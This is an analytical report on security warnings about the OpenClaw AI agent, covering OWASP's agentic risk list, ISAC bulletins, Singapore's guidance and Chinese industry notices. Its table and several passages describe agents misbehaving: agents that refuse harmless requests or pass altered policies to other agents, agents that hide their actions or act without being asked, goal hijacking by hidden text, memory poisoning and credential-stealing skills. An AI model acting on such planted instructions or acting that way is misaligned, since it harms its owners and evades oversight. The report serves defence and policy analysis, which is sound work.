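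Early in the year, several security vendors told companies to keep personal agents off work devices. Srinivasan and Rao think this advice is correct but insufficient: "You cannot build a security program on 'please don't.'" The same objection applies to NIFA's advice not to install OpenClaw on computers that handle customer information. A financial firm can adopt that rule quickly, but it also needs a way to find out who is breaking it.

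A breach in August 2025 shows why misuse of an agent's access can be hard to notice. Attackers stole access tokens from Drift, an AI chatbot platform that companies had connected to their customer records in Salesforce. Over ten days they used the tokens to query the records of more than 700 organisations. They used no malware, and every request looked like Drift's normal activity. Drift is a different kind of product from OpenClaw, but Srinivasan and Rao argue that a personal agent on an analyst's laptop is worse in one respect because, unlike with Drift, nobody in charge chose to use it.

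They recommend that a company first find out, within a week, which employees run personal agents on its devices and what those agents can reach. It should have a policy on installing skills and making outside connections within a quarter, and be running coding agents in sandboxes within a year. AIIA's checklist does not give an order of work.

The coalition published a paper in January on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, and another in April on agents' identities. According to Srinivasan and Rao, the MCP paper covers tool poisoning, in which a tool carries hostile instructions, and the confused deputy problem.

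In its work on both subjects, the coalition treats each agent as a separate identity, much as a company treats a new employee. The agent gets access only to what its job requires, and somebody reviews that access regularly. Its tokens expire quickly and require proof of possession, which means a token works only with a secret key that the rightful holder keeps, so a thief who copied the token alone could not use it. The tokens stolen from Drift had no expiry date and no limits on scope, so short-lived tokens with a narrow scope would have given the attackers much less time and data.

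Securing MCP does not secure the whole agent, because the protocol governs only the tool calls that go through it, and a skill with its own script can act without it. Srinivasan and Rao therefore want every action to pass through a checkpoint that the company controls, which is essentially the reference monitor that security researchers recommend. The coalition also holds that nobody should be able to change an agent's permissions by instructing it in ordinary language. Srinivasan and Rao acknowledge that the coalition's guidance on coding assistants is "principled rather than prescriptive", and that the industry has no standard yet for managing agents' identities.

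They also describe a risk for people who run models locally, perhaps to keep their data private. Some common model files can run code as soon as a program loads them, and a skill could download such a file to a laptop without any company check. The coalition published a specification for signing models in September 2025 and recommends safer file formats. However, Hugging Face, where many developers get their models, does not require signatures.

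### OWASP's list as a shared vocabulary

OWASP published its list of the top ten risks for agentic applications on 9 December 2025, about two weeks after OpenClaw's first release. Hundreds of people contributed, and the reviewers included specialists from Microsoft, Amazon, the Alan Turing Institute and the American standards agency NIST. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) presents the list as part of a "shared language" for the field.

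Each risk has a code. The examples in the table come from OpenClaw research and incidents, or show how the risk could arise in OpenClaw. They are not OWASP's.

| Code and risk | Meaning | Example with OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Hidden text changes what the agent is trying to do | A web page makes the agent drop its owner's request |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | The agent does harm with a legitimate tool | The agent cancels a stranger's gym reservation |
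| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Credentials give access beyond the intended scope | Someone reads the agent's keys through an exposed control page |
| ASI04 Supply chain vulnerabilities | A component from elsewhere is harmful | A skill from ClawHub steals passwords |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run unsafe code | The agent runs a helper script that collects credentials |
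| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Planted text affects later behaviour | A false rule makes the agent refuse harmless requests |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | A forged message misleads another agent | The agent acts on a message without checking who sent it |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected systems | An agent passes an altered policy on to other agents |
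| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve something harmful | An owner approves a false note because it sounds plausible |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent hides its actions or pursues its own course | The agent creates a dating profile that its owner didn't ask for |

A bank and a software supplier can use the codes to discuss the same risk without first agreeing on terms. A company can also use them to check whether its controls cover all ten risks. FINOS, a foundation that supports open-source software in finance, uses the codes in the AI governance framework in its *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

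These codes help describe attacks that older vocabularies do not cover well. A category of coding error suits a missing permission check, but it poorly describes an agent that obeys a stranger's email. In its February investigation of OpenClaw, MITRE, which maintains ATLAS, argued that the most dangerous attacks may not depend on low-level bugs alone but may be "high-level abuses of trust, configuration, and autonomy", in which attackers turn the agent's intended features against its owner.

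A single event can fit several codes. A malicious skill could count as ASI04 because of how it arrived, ASI01 because it redirected the agent and ASI05 because of the code it ran. Two companies that each record one code per incident could report the same attack differently, which makes combined totals less informative.

The list also doesn't show how often each risk causes harm. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that "These are not theoretical risks", but their announcement gives an example for only six of the ten. It gives none for identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or misplaced human trust.

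### Bulletins and traffic-light labels

An ISAC bulletin usually covers a specific threat and includes details that a security team can use immediately. Health-ISAC's *Oracle E-Business Suite Vulnerability Exploited in Extortion Attacks* (2025), a typical example, identifies the flaw by its CVE number and lists network addresses and file fingerprints that hospitals can search for on their own systems.

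A similar bulletin on OpenClaw could list the fingerprints of malicious skills or the accounts that published them. It would be less useful against prompt injection, which has no fixed wording to search for.

ISACs label their material under the Traffic Light Protocol, which tells recipients how far they may share it.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the people who receive it directly |
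| AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's own organisation |
| AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, where they need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community |
| CLEAR (formerly WHITE) | Anyone |

An industry body can use the labels to restrict a full report while making a summary public. On 30 March 2026, WaterISAC, which serves American water utilities, posted its *Quarterly Water Sector Incident Summary, October to December 2025* (2026) with an AMBER label. Outsiders can see the title but can't open the report. WaterISAC also posted a one-page summary labelled CLEAR, which it recommended for managers and non-technical staff.

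None of the ISACs for health, water, retail, or research and education appears to have published a notice about OpenClaw. The twelve most recent items in Health-ISAC's AI listing, from late April to mid-July 2026, include articles on unapproved AI in hospitals and the risks of agents, but none has OpenClaw in its title.

The ISACs did not necessarily ignore it. The American Hospital Association's *H-ISAC* lists daily headlines labelled GREEN from 27 January to 11 February, the period in which OpenClaw's first serious flaws and the malicious skills on ClawHub became known. Those headlines may have covered both. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the incomplete public record what ISAC members knew or when.

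Financial firms have their own centre, FS-ISAC, which issued the advisory *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* in April 2026 and later updated it. The advisory concerns the risk that attackers will use AI to find flaws in a bank's software faster than the bank can fix them. That risk is different, so the advisory should not count as a warning about OpenClaw.

One of the updated version's twelve recommendations covers a firm's own agents. FS-ISAC advises firms to separate the model from the authority to act, so that ordinary code checks permissions and carries out approved actions while the model never holds credentials. It also recommends limiting an agent's steps, running time and cost. A cost limit would have helped the Reddit user whose agent repeated a failed task all night.

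### How one warning reached hospitals

Trade associations also pass on official guidance. In spring 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and partners in other countries published guidance called *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. In May, the American Hospital Association told its members about it in a one-paragraph notice.

The association said that the guidance deals mainly with agents built on language models, and that it covers security risks and the steps for designing, deploying and operating agents safely. It also gave the names and email addresses of two members of its cybersecurity staff who could answer questions. The notice contained no instructions, so a hospital's security officer would have to open the original guidance to find them.

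WaterISAC passed the same guidance to water utilities on 7 May. *CISA and Partners Release Guidance for Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (Snow, 2026) summarised it and added an analyst's note recommending least privilege, continuous monitoring and segmentation (dividing a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest). The note gave utilities slightly more to act on than the hospital notice did. However, both notices relay the same government document, so they are not independent evidence of a threat.

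This kind of relay is useful mainly because it reaches more people. A small hospital may have someone who reads the American Hospital Association's news but nobody who follows CISA's publications. The association also collects government alerts and Health-ISAC reports in *Cyber Threat Intelligence, Alerts and Reports*, though some require a member login.

The drawback is that detail is lost at each step. Neither notice mentions OpenClaw, so neither would prompt a hospital or a utility to look for it on employees' computers. Healthcare organisations had some reason to look, since Cruz had found exposed installations on their networks in the winter.

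### Singapore's case study and advisory

Singapore's government has addressed OpenClaw by name, in a case study that IMDA published on 14 May 2026 and a short advisory that the Cyber Security Agency published on 28 May.

The two documents serve a broader audience than the technical bodies do. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (IMDA, 2026) distinguishes personal experiments, internal company use and services for customers, with stronger safeguards for the riskier uses. *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, 2026) lists six recommendations for individuals and, separately, ten for organisations. A person at home can follow the advice to keep passwords and financial records out of the agent's reach. Srinivasan and Rao, by contrast, write for security professionals, who know what access tokens are and can change how their company issues them.

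IMDA's evidence is mostly about OpenClaw itself. It cites more than 400 CVEs as of late April, over 100 of them rated high and over ten critical, and more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub. It doesn't describe an incident with an identifiable victim, and its example of memory poisoning is a hypothetical in which two notes that look harmless separately combine to make the agent send out financial data. The Coalition for Secure AI, by contrast, cites the Drift breach, which had many known victims but involved another product.

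IMDA also relied heavily on industry. Grab, Microsoft, Tencent and two smaller companies contributed their experience, as did two government agencies. IMDA tells readers to base their tests for prompt injection on material from OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance, and it lists China's guidelines of 22 March among its references. Tencent's cloud business had already helped write AIIA's guide. When these documents give the same advice, this is partly because they share contributors.

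IMDA gives more specific advice than the coalition on how to manage an installation. It notes that OpenClaw by default writes its logs to a temporary folder, which the computer clears at every restart, and tells owners to move them. It recommends giving the agent placeholders instead of real keys and having a separate service insert the key when a request goes out, so that a hijacked agent could still misuse the connection but couldn't reveal the key. It also recommends keeping the off switch, the logging and the network rules where the agent can't change them.

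IMDA also wants owners to test their safeguards. An owner might ask the agent to open a file it shouldn't be able to read, or ask it to clean up a folder and check that it shows a preview and waits for approval before deleting anything. If an agent has been compromised, IMDA advises rebuilding its whole environment from a clean copy, because a restart would leave a poisoned memory in place.

IMDA warns that containers and virtual machines may not isolate an agent well enough, because containers share the core of the host's operating system. That reason does not apply to virtual machines, which run their own operating systems. The warning could lead readers to wrongly conclude that the two offer equal protection.

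The Cyber Security Agency based its recommendations on the case study but was more cautious about alternatives to OpenClaw. IMDA had described Nvidia's NemoClaw as a more secure version, whereas the agency told organisations to verify for themselves that such variants meet their security needs. In the tests by Niu and colleagues, NemoClaw did little better than OpenClaw, which supports the agency's caution.

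Both Singaporean documents describe the software as it was in May, before OpenClaw 2.0. IMDA wrote that OpenClaw had no built-in support for detailed per-user permissions, but owners can now give colleagues different roles. The technical bodies have updated their material more often. The Cloud Security Alliance added its note in June, and the Coalition for Secure AI is preparing a second version of its MCP guidance. Their general principles also depend less on any one release. Owners can still follow the case study's advice on keys and approvals, but its description of OpenClaw's settings needs checking against the current documentation.

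## Why industry bodies warn, and what the warnings change

Industry bodies rarely give every reason for a warning. Their documents on OpenClaw state some motives, and readers have to infer others from who wrote a document, when it came out and who stood to gain. Five explanations fit at least some of the evidence:

- Monitoring costs less when companies share it.
- Employees install agents without approval.
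- One company's failure can hurt customers and trust across a sector.
- Associations pass on government policy.
- Members can sell safer versions of the agent.

### Shared work, unapproved agents and harm to a sector

AIIA promised to track the risks of OpenClaw continuously and share warnings with members, according to Coinlive. AIIA did not mention the time this could save members, but a rough calculation suggests that it would save some. The OpenClaw project received about 12 security reports a day in the spring. If each takes five minutes to read, 100 companies working separately would spend 100 hours a day reading them, while a shared team would spend one. Each company would still have to check which reports apply to its own installations. AIIA's April guide relies on earlier notices and shows little sign of continuous monitoring.

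Bodies outside China openly state their concern about unapproved agents. Srinivasan and Rao, for instance, built their advice for the Coalition for Secure AI around an employee who brings a personal agent to work. In Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, Walt Powell of the IT provider CDW says that developers often install the agent without formal review. Another security executive cites a February report in which the vendor Permiso found unauthorised use in 22% of the organisations it monitored, though one vendor's customers may not be typical.

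For AIIA, this motive is an inference. Its guide mentions shared accounts and staff who grant excessive permissions, but its checklist starts after a company has decided to deploy an agent.

Du reports that NIFA warned that internet finance firms are attractive targets because they handle customers' money, accounts and personal financial data. It is reasonable to infer that one firm's failure would also damage trust in the others, though NIFA did not say this. If an agent at one online lender sends customers' money to a thief, customers of other lenders can't easily tell whether theirs runs the same software, and some may leave. The careless lender doesn't pay for its competitors' losses, so it has less reason to be careful than would be best for the sector. An association that can hold all its members to a standard is well placed to deal with this.

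### Passing on government policy

This explanation best fits the dates and citations. AIIA published its notice one day after the industry ministry's suggestions, and NIFA named the ministry's platform and the national emergency response team as sources. Both associations therefore acknowledge using government material. Neither says an official asked it to issue a warning, so that can only be inferred.

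The same institutions also appear in both state and industry warnings. Trivium China reported the emergency response team's alert together with remarks by Wei Liang, a vice president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. That academy is listed first among the organisations that wrote AIIA's guide. The joint guidelines of 22 March, which Cui covered, are the clearest case because they carry the names of both a state body and an association.

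AIIA also passes on the government's wish for growth. In its guide's preface, it says safe deployment will support "new quality productive forces", an official slogan for growth led by technology. This may explain why AIIA advises companies on how to deploy agents rather than on whether to avoid them.

Government warnings can spread without an association's help. A Chinese university's notice, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, closely follows the emergency response team's alert as China Daily (2026) reported it, and adds a warning about strangers who charge to install the agent. AIIA and NIFA therefore mainly contributed the checklist and the reasoning about finance, rather than the basic message.

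### Who sells the safer version

At least four of the eight organisations that wrote AIIA's guide had launched or announced OpenClaw-based services by mid-March. *'Raise a lobster'* (Gordon, 2026) lists Tencent Cloud and Baidu among the cloud providers that had adopted OpenClaw or a spin-off. MiniMax launched its own version, MaxClaw, in late February, according to a Bloomberg report published in The Star, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, had also announced an OpenClaw-based service.

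| Author of the guide | Known OpenClaw-based service by mid-March |
|---|---|
| Tencent Cloud | Its own version of OpenClaw; Tencent also released an agent called WorkBuddy |
| Baidu | A version of OpenClaw or a spin-off |
| Zhipu | An announced OpenClaw-based service |
| MiniMax | MaxClaw |
| Huawei, iFlytek, StepFun | No named product in the reports by Gordon or The Star |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | None named; it is a research institute that rates AI products |

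AIIA says that leading Chinese firms offer one-click installation and hosting. This could include Huawei, but AIIA names no products. It also does not say which of the guide's authors sell the services the guide covers.

A lot of money was at stake. The Star reports that enthusiasm for OpenClaw helped raise MiniMax's share price by nearly 640% in the two months after its listing. The company was then worth about US$49 billion, more than Baidu.

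Some of AIIA's advice could favour those who wrote it. AIIA advises providers to check the model supplier's credentials and, for sensitive data, to prefer outside services with a security certificate. Both precautions are sensible, but an established company can meet the requirements more easily than a new one.

Other advice costs its authors money or makes it easier for their customers to leave. AIIA assigns most of its checklist to providers, including deadlines for fixing flaws. It tells customers to export their prompts, settings and records in a readable format that they can take elsewhere, and it treats running the agent on a company's own machines as a legitimate choice. A guide written only to sell hosting would probably leave these out.

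The main argument for AIIA's choice of authors is that people who build and host agents know the risks best. Gordon describes Tencent engineers installing OpenClaw for students, retirees and office workers, while nearly 1,000 people queued outside the company's headquarters. Those engineers presumably saw which settings confused people, and a hosting company can see failures that outsiders can't. That is a good reason to include them, but the guide contains no incident data or test results, so readers can't check how much of that experience went into it. AIIA could keep the same authors, disclose their products and publish some of what they have learned.

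A sales motive for the guide is an inference. The government warnings came first, and AIIA would probably have responded to them even if none of its members sold an agent. Commercial interest is more likely to have affected the guide's content than the decision to warn.

Security companies benefited more directly. NSFOCUS's *Building an OpenClaw Defense System with Multiple-Layer Protection* cites warnings from "authoritative security agencies" before presenting the company's own defences. GMT Eight's *Lobster” Contained* (2026) reports that Ant Digital launched its security product "Lobster Guardian" on 19 March, four days after NIFA's alert, and offered free protection to 100 partner firms. Those firms could later become paying customers.

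The overlap also exists outside China. Microsoft contributed to Singapore's case study on OpenClaw, which appeared in May, and in June announced its own agent built on OpenClaw.

### Government orders and company rules

The best-documented restrictions came a month before the Chinese industry notices from AIIA and NIFA, so the notices can't have caused them. By 8 February, the South Korean technology companies Kakao, Naver and Danggeun had told employees they could not use OpenClaw freely at work. Seo (2026), in *AI Freely Controls Computers*, quotes Kakao as saying it restricted the agent on its internal network and work devices to protect company information. According to Seo, Korean companies had not formally banned a specific AI tool since early 2025, when concern about the Chinese model DeepSeek led to similar measures.

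Chinese state bodies also acted before the associations did. On 11 March, Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices in the preceding days. The Star's copy of the report describes several levels of restriction:

- Some notices warned against installing OpenClaw on office devices.
- Some required approval before use.
- Some banned certain employees from installing it on office computers, or on personal phones that used the company's network.
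- Several told recipients to report existing copies for security checks and possible removal.

One source said a ban also covered the families of military personnel. All the sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*).

The associations' notices came too late to have prompted the state notices that Bloomberg described. The state notices also carried more force, because an employee ordered to report an installation has to answer to a superior, while a company that ignored AIIA's checklist faced no stated penalty.

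The effect of NIFA's alert is harder to separate from that of other warnings. GMT Eight says that several banks received supervisory notices and that some banned the agent internally. Tom's Hardware reports that China's central bank had issued a separate warning about AI in finance in the week of the state restrictions. A bank that restricted OpenClaw in late March could therefore have been following its supervisor, the central bank or NIFA. GMT Eight is also unreliable on this point, since it calls NIFA's advice a "direct prohibition".

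ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, set its own rules for these agents. Its security team warned employees about five risks, including prompt injection, malicious plugins and theft of sensitive data. It told them to avoid running the agents in core production systems and to prefer approved tools such as ByteClaw, a managed version with central control of logins and permissions. TechNode's report on the rules does not link them to an industry notice.

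ByteClaw runs on an enterprise product from Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. It gives employees a safer alternative, which may work better than a ban they are likely to ignore. It also gives ByteDance a large internal trial of a product it can sell.

In each of these cases, the recorded reason for the restriction is either a government order or the company's own concern for its data. Some managers may have read an industry notice and acted on it without saying so. A company that already wanted to restrict the agent may also have used AIIA's checklist to decide how.

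### Adoption continued

While central authorities were restricting OpenClaw, local governments were paying companies to use it. Gordon reports grants of up to 10 million yuan (about US$1.4 million) in Shenzhen's Longgang district for companies with a single founder and shareholder. The city of Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for advances in robotics and industry that used OpenClaw. In early February, thousands of people had attended a training session run by a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

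These offers meant that a company could receive a warning from one part of the state and an offer of money from another. Local officials made most of the offers before the warnings or at about the same time, so the offers don't show that officials ignored the warnings. A company could follow the warning and still use the money to build a well-isolated agent, but a start-up competing for a grant has a reason to move quickly.

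Companies also kept releasing products. On 12 March, the day of AIIA's notice, the Chinese AI company SenseTime announced that it had connected its office assistant to OpenClaw. Engineers charged 500 yuan (about US$72) to install the agent at a customer's home or office, and offered to remove it for a fee. In mid-April, China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026) still described a surge in adoption. In South Korea, Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* found that use kept growing despite the warnings.

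AIIA's guide describes trials of agents in finance, manufacturing and government, sectors where the warnings were strictest. The trials ran on private systems with isolated internal networks and minimal permissions. AIIA does not say when they began or how many there were. If its description is accurate, organisations in these sectors were still using agents, under conditions close to those the warnings recommended.

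Microsoft took a similar course. Barry's *Satya Nadella Called OpenClaw a 'Virus.'* reports that Microsoft's chief executive told an audience in March that OpenClaw was innovative, but that releasing it would be "considered Microsoft launching a virus". Other accounts date the remark to February. 404 Media reports that Microsoft had been testing an internal assistant called ClawPilot since March, as part of a plan to bring OpenClaw to its office software. GeekWire reports that by 1 May ClawPilot had more than 3,000 daily users inside the company, up from 100 a week earlier. Meanwhile, Microsoft's Defender security team was advising that OpenClaw was "not appropriate to run on a standard personal or enterprise workstation".

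The result was Scout, an assistant that Microsoft announced in June. Microsoft says it treats the container the agent runs in as untrusted, and keeps the agent's identity, access tokens and rules outside it. Every software package comes through a supply chain that Microsoft checks and signs. The first release is experimental, and customers have to enrol, configure their device policies and opt in.

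Zbyněk Sopuch, of the data-security company Safetica, told Barry that the reversal shows competitive pressure "will almost always win in the end". He is right that the warnings did not keep Microsoft out of the market, but the company added the kind of outside controls that security researchers recommend before releasing the software its chief executive had criticised. Microsoft's account includes no test results, so it is unclear how much safer Scout is. Internal documents obtained by 404 Media describe a plan to "make people addicted" to Scout before adding more functions. Heavier use would give any remaining flaw more opportunities to cause harm.

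### No before-and-after measurement

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of company or user behaviour before and after an industry warning. The closest evidence is a GMT Eight article reporting that vendors received fewer enquiries about deploying OpenClaw and more about security and compliance. The article gives no numbers for this change and names no vendors, and the change followed government notices as well as NIFA's alert. It also reports that personal use remained strong, with more than 200,000 downloads a day.

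Internet scans don't show whether the warnings worked either. Censys counted more exposed control panels in early April than before the March warnings, and fewer in data that run to July. Exposure might have grown faster without the warnings, and the later fall could have come from owners moving to hosted services or losing interest. The scans also cover the whole world, while AIIA and NIFA were addressing Chinese companies.

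In Chinese scans, Qihoo 360's count at the end of March was about a quarter lower than QiAnXin's in the middle of the month, but the two companies may not have counted the same things, so comparing the figures is unreliable.

A useful study would compare AIIA's members with similar companies that did not belong to it. In an invented example, 40% of both groups let employees install any skill before the notice, and afterwards the share falls to 25% among members and 30% among the others. Government orders, news coverage or software updates could explain the 10-point fall that both groups share. The members' additional five-point fall could be attributed to membership and the notice if the groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. This could underestimate the effect, because companies outside AIIA can read its guide too.

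AIIA could collect such data through its self-assessment checklist. Companies would have to complete it before and after receiving help. Someone would also need to check a sample of the answers, since managers may report their written policy rather than what employees do.

### Four objections to the warnings

Some critics think the warnings exaggerate the danger. The Asia Business Daily reported the Korean bans alongside praise for the agent's usefulness and a call to build and test as much as possible. All the experts Infosecurity Magazine consulted opposed a universal ban, though one accepted that a ban might suit highly regulated industries. Fernando Tucci, of Trend Micro's AI security business, called a blanket ban "lazy" because it leads people to hide their use.

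This is a good argument against bans, but most of the industry documents don't recommend them. Official advice from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, for example, describes real productivity gains alongside serious risks. Jamieson O'Reilly, who advises the OpenClaw project on security and has every reason to want it to succeed, told Infosecurity Magazine that there was "no perfectly secure set-up". The warnings are well founded on how much damage an agent could do, but much weaker on how often it happens. Retellings that turn their advice into a prohibition make them sound more extreme than they are.

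Warnings can also go out of date. The notification centre warns about default settings that let any outside address connect, but this may no longer apply, since the university notice attributes that default to older versions of the Gateway. Somebody with a newer version could spend time on a problem they don't have and overlook a dangerous skill. AIIA promises to keep updating its guide but gives no schedule. Much of its advice, such as cancelling keys when an agent is retired, doesn't depend on the version. But specific advice is easier to follow, so it is better to state which version each claim describes than to give only general advice.

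The criticism that warnings shift responsibility to users is more convincing. AIIA holds individuals directly responsible for how they use the agent, the security of their data and the consequences of the agent's actions. This is fair when an owner knowingly gives an agent access to a bank account, but less so when a skill that looked harmless steals a password, because most people can't inspect a skill's code.

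AIIA would reply that it gives providers more checklist items than users, and tells providers to explain the risks and each side's duties in clear language. But the user's list doesn't distinguish a person at home from a large company. It tells the user to appoint a dedicated security administrator and set alarm thresholds, which a retiree who had the agent installed at Tencent's headquarters can't realistically do. Safer defaults and a separate, shorter list for individuals would each make the division of responsibility fairer.

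Security requirements can favour large vendors over small developers, because a big cloud provider can spread the cost of monitoring, certification and emergency staff over thousands of customers. Tucci, whose employer sells security for AI agents, sees a similar danger in OpenAI's support for OpenClaw, because "securing" the project could mean moving its users into OpenAI's products.

Large vendors have more people to watch for attacks and fix flaws, and a company without a security team may well be safer with a managed service than with its own installation. But a well-known name is not evidence that a particular product resists attack, as Niu and colleagues' tests of Nvidia's NemoClaw showed. Industry bodies could reduce large vendors' advantage by asking vendors for comparable test results, including how much legitimate work each product can still do.
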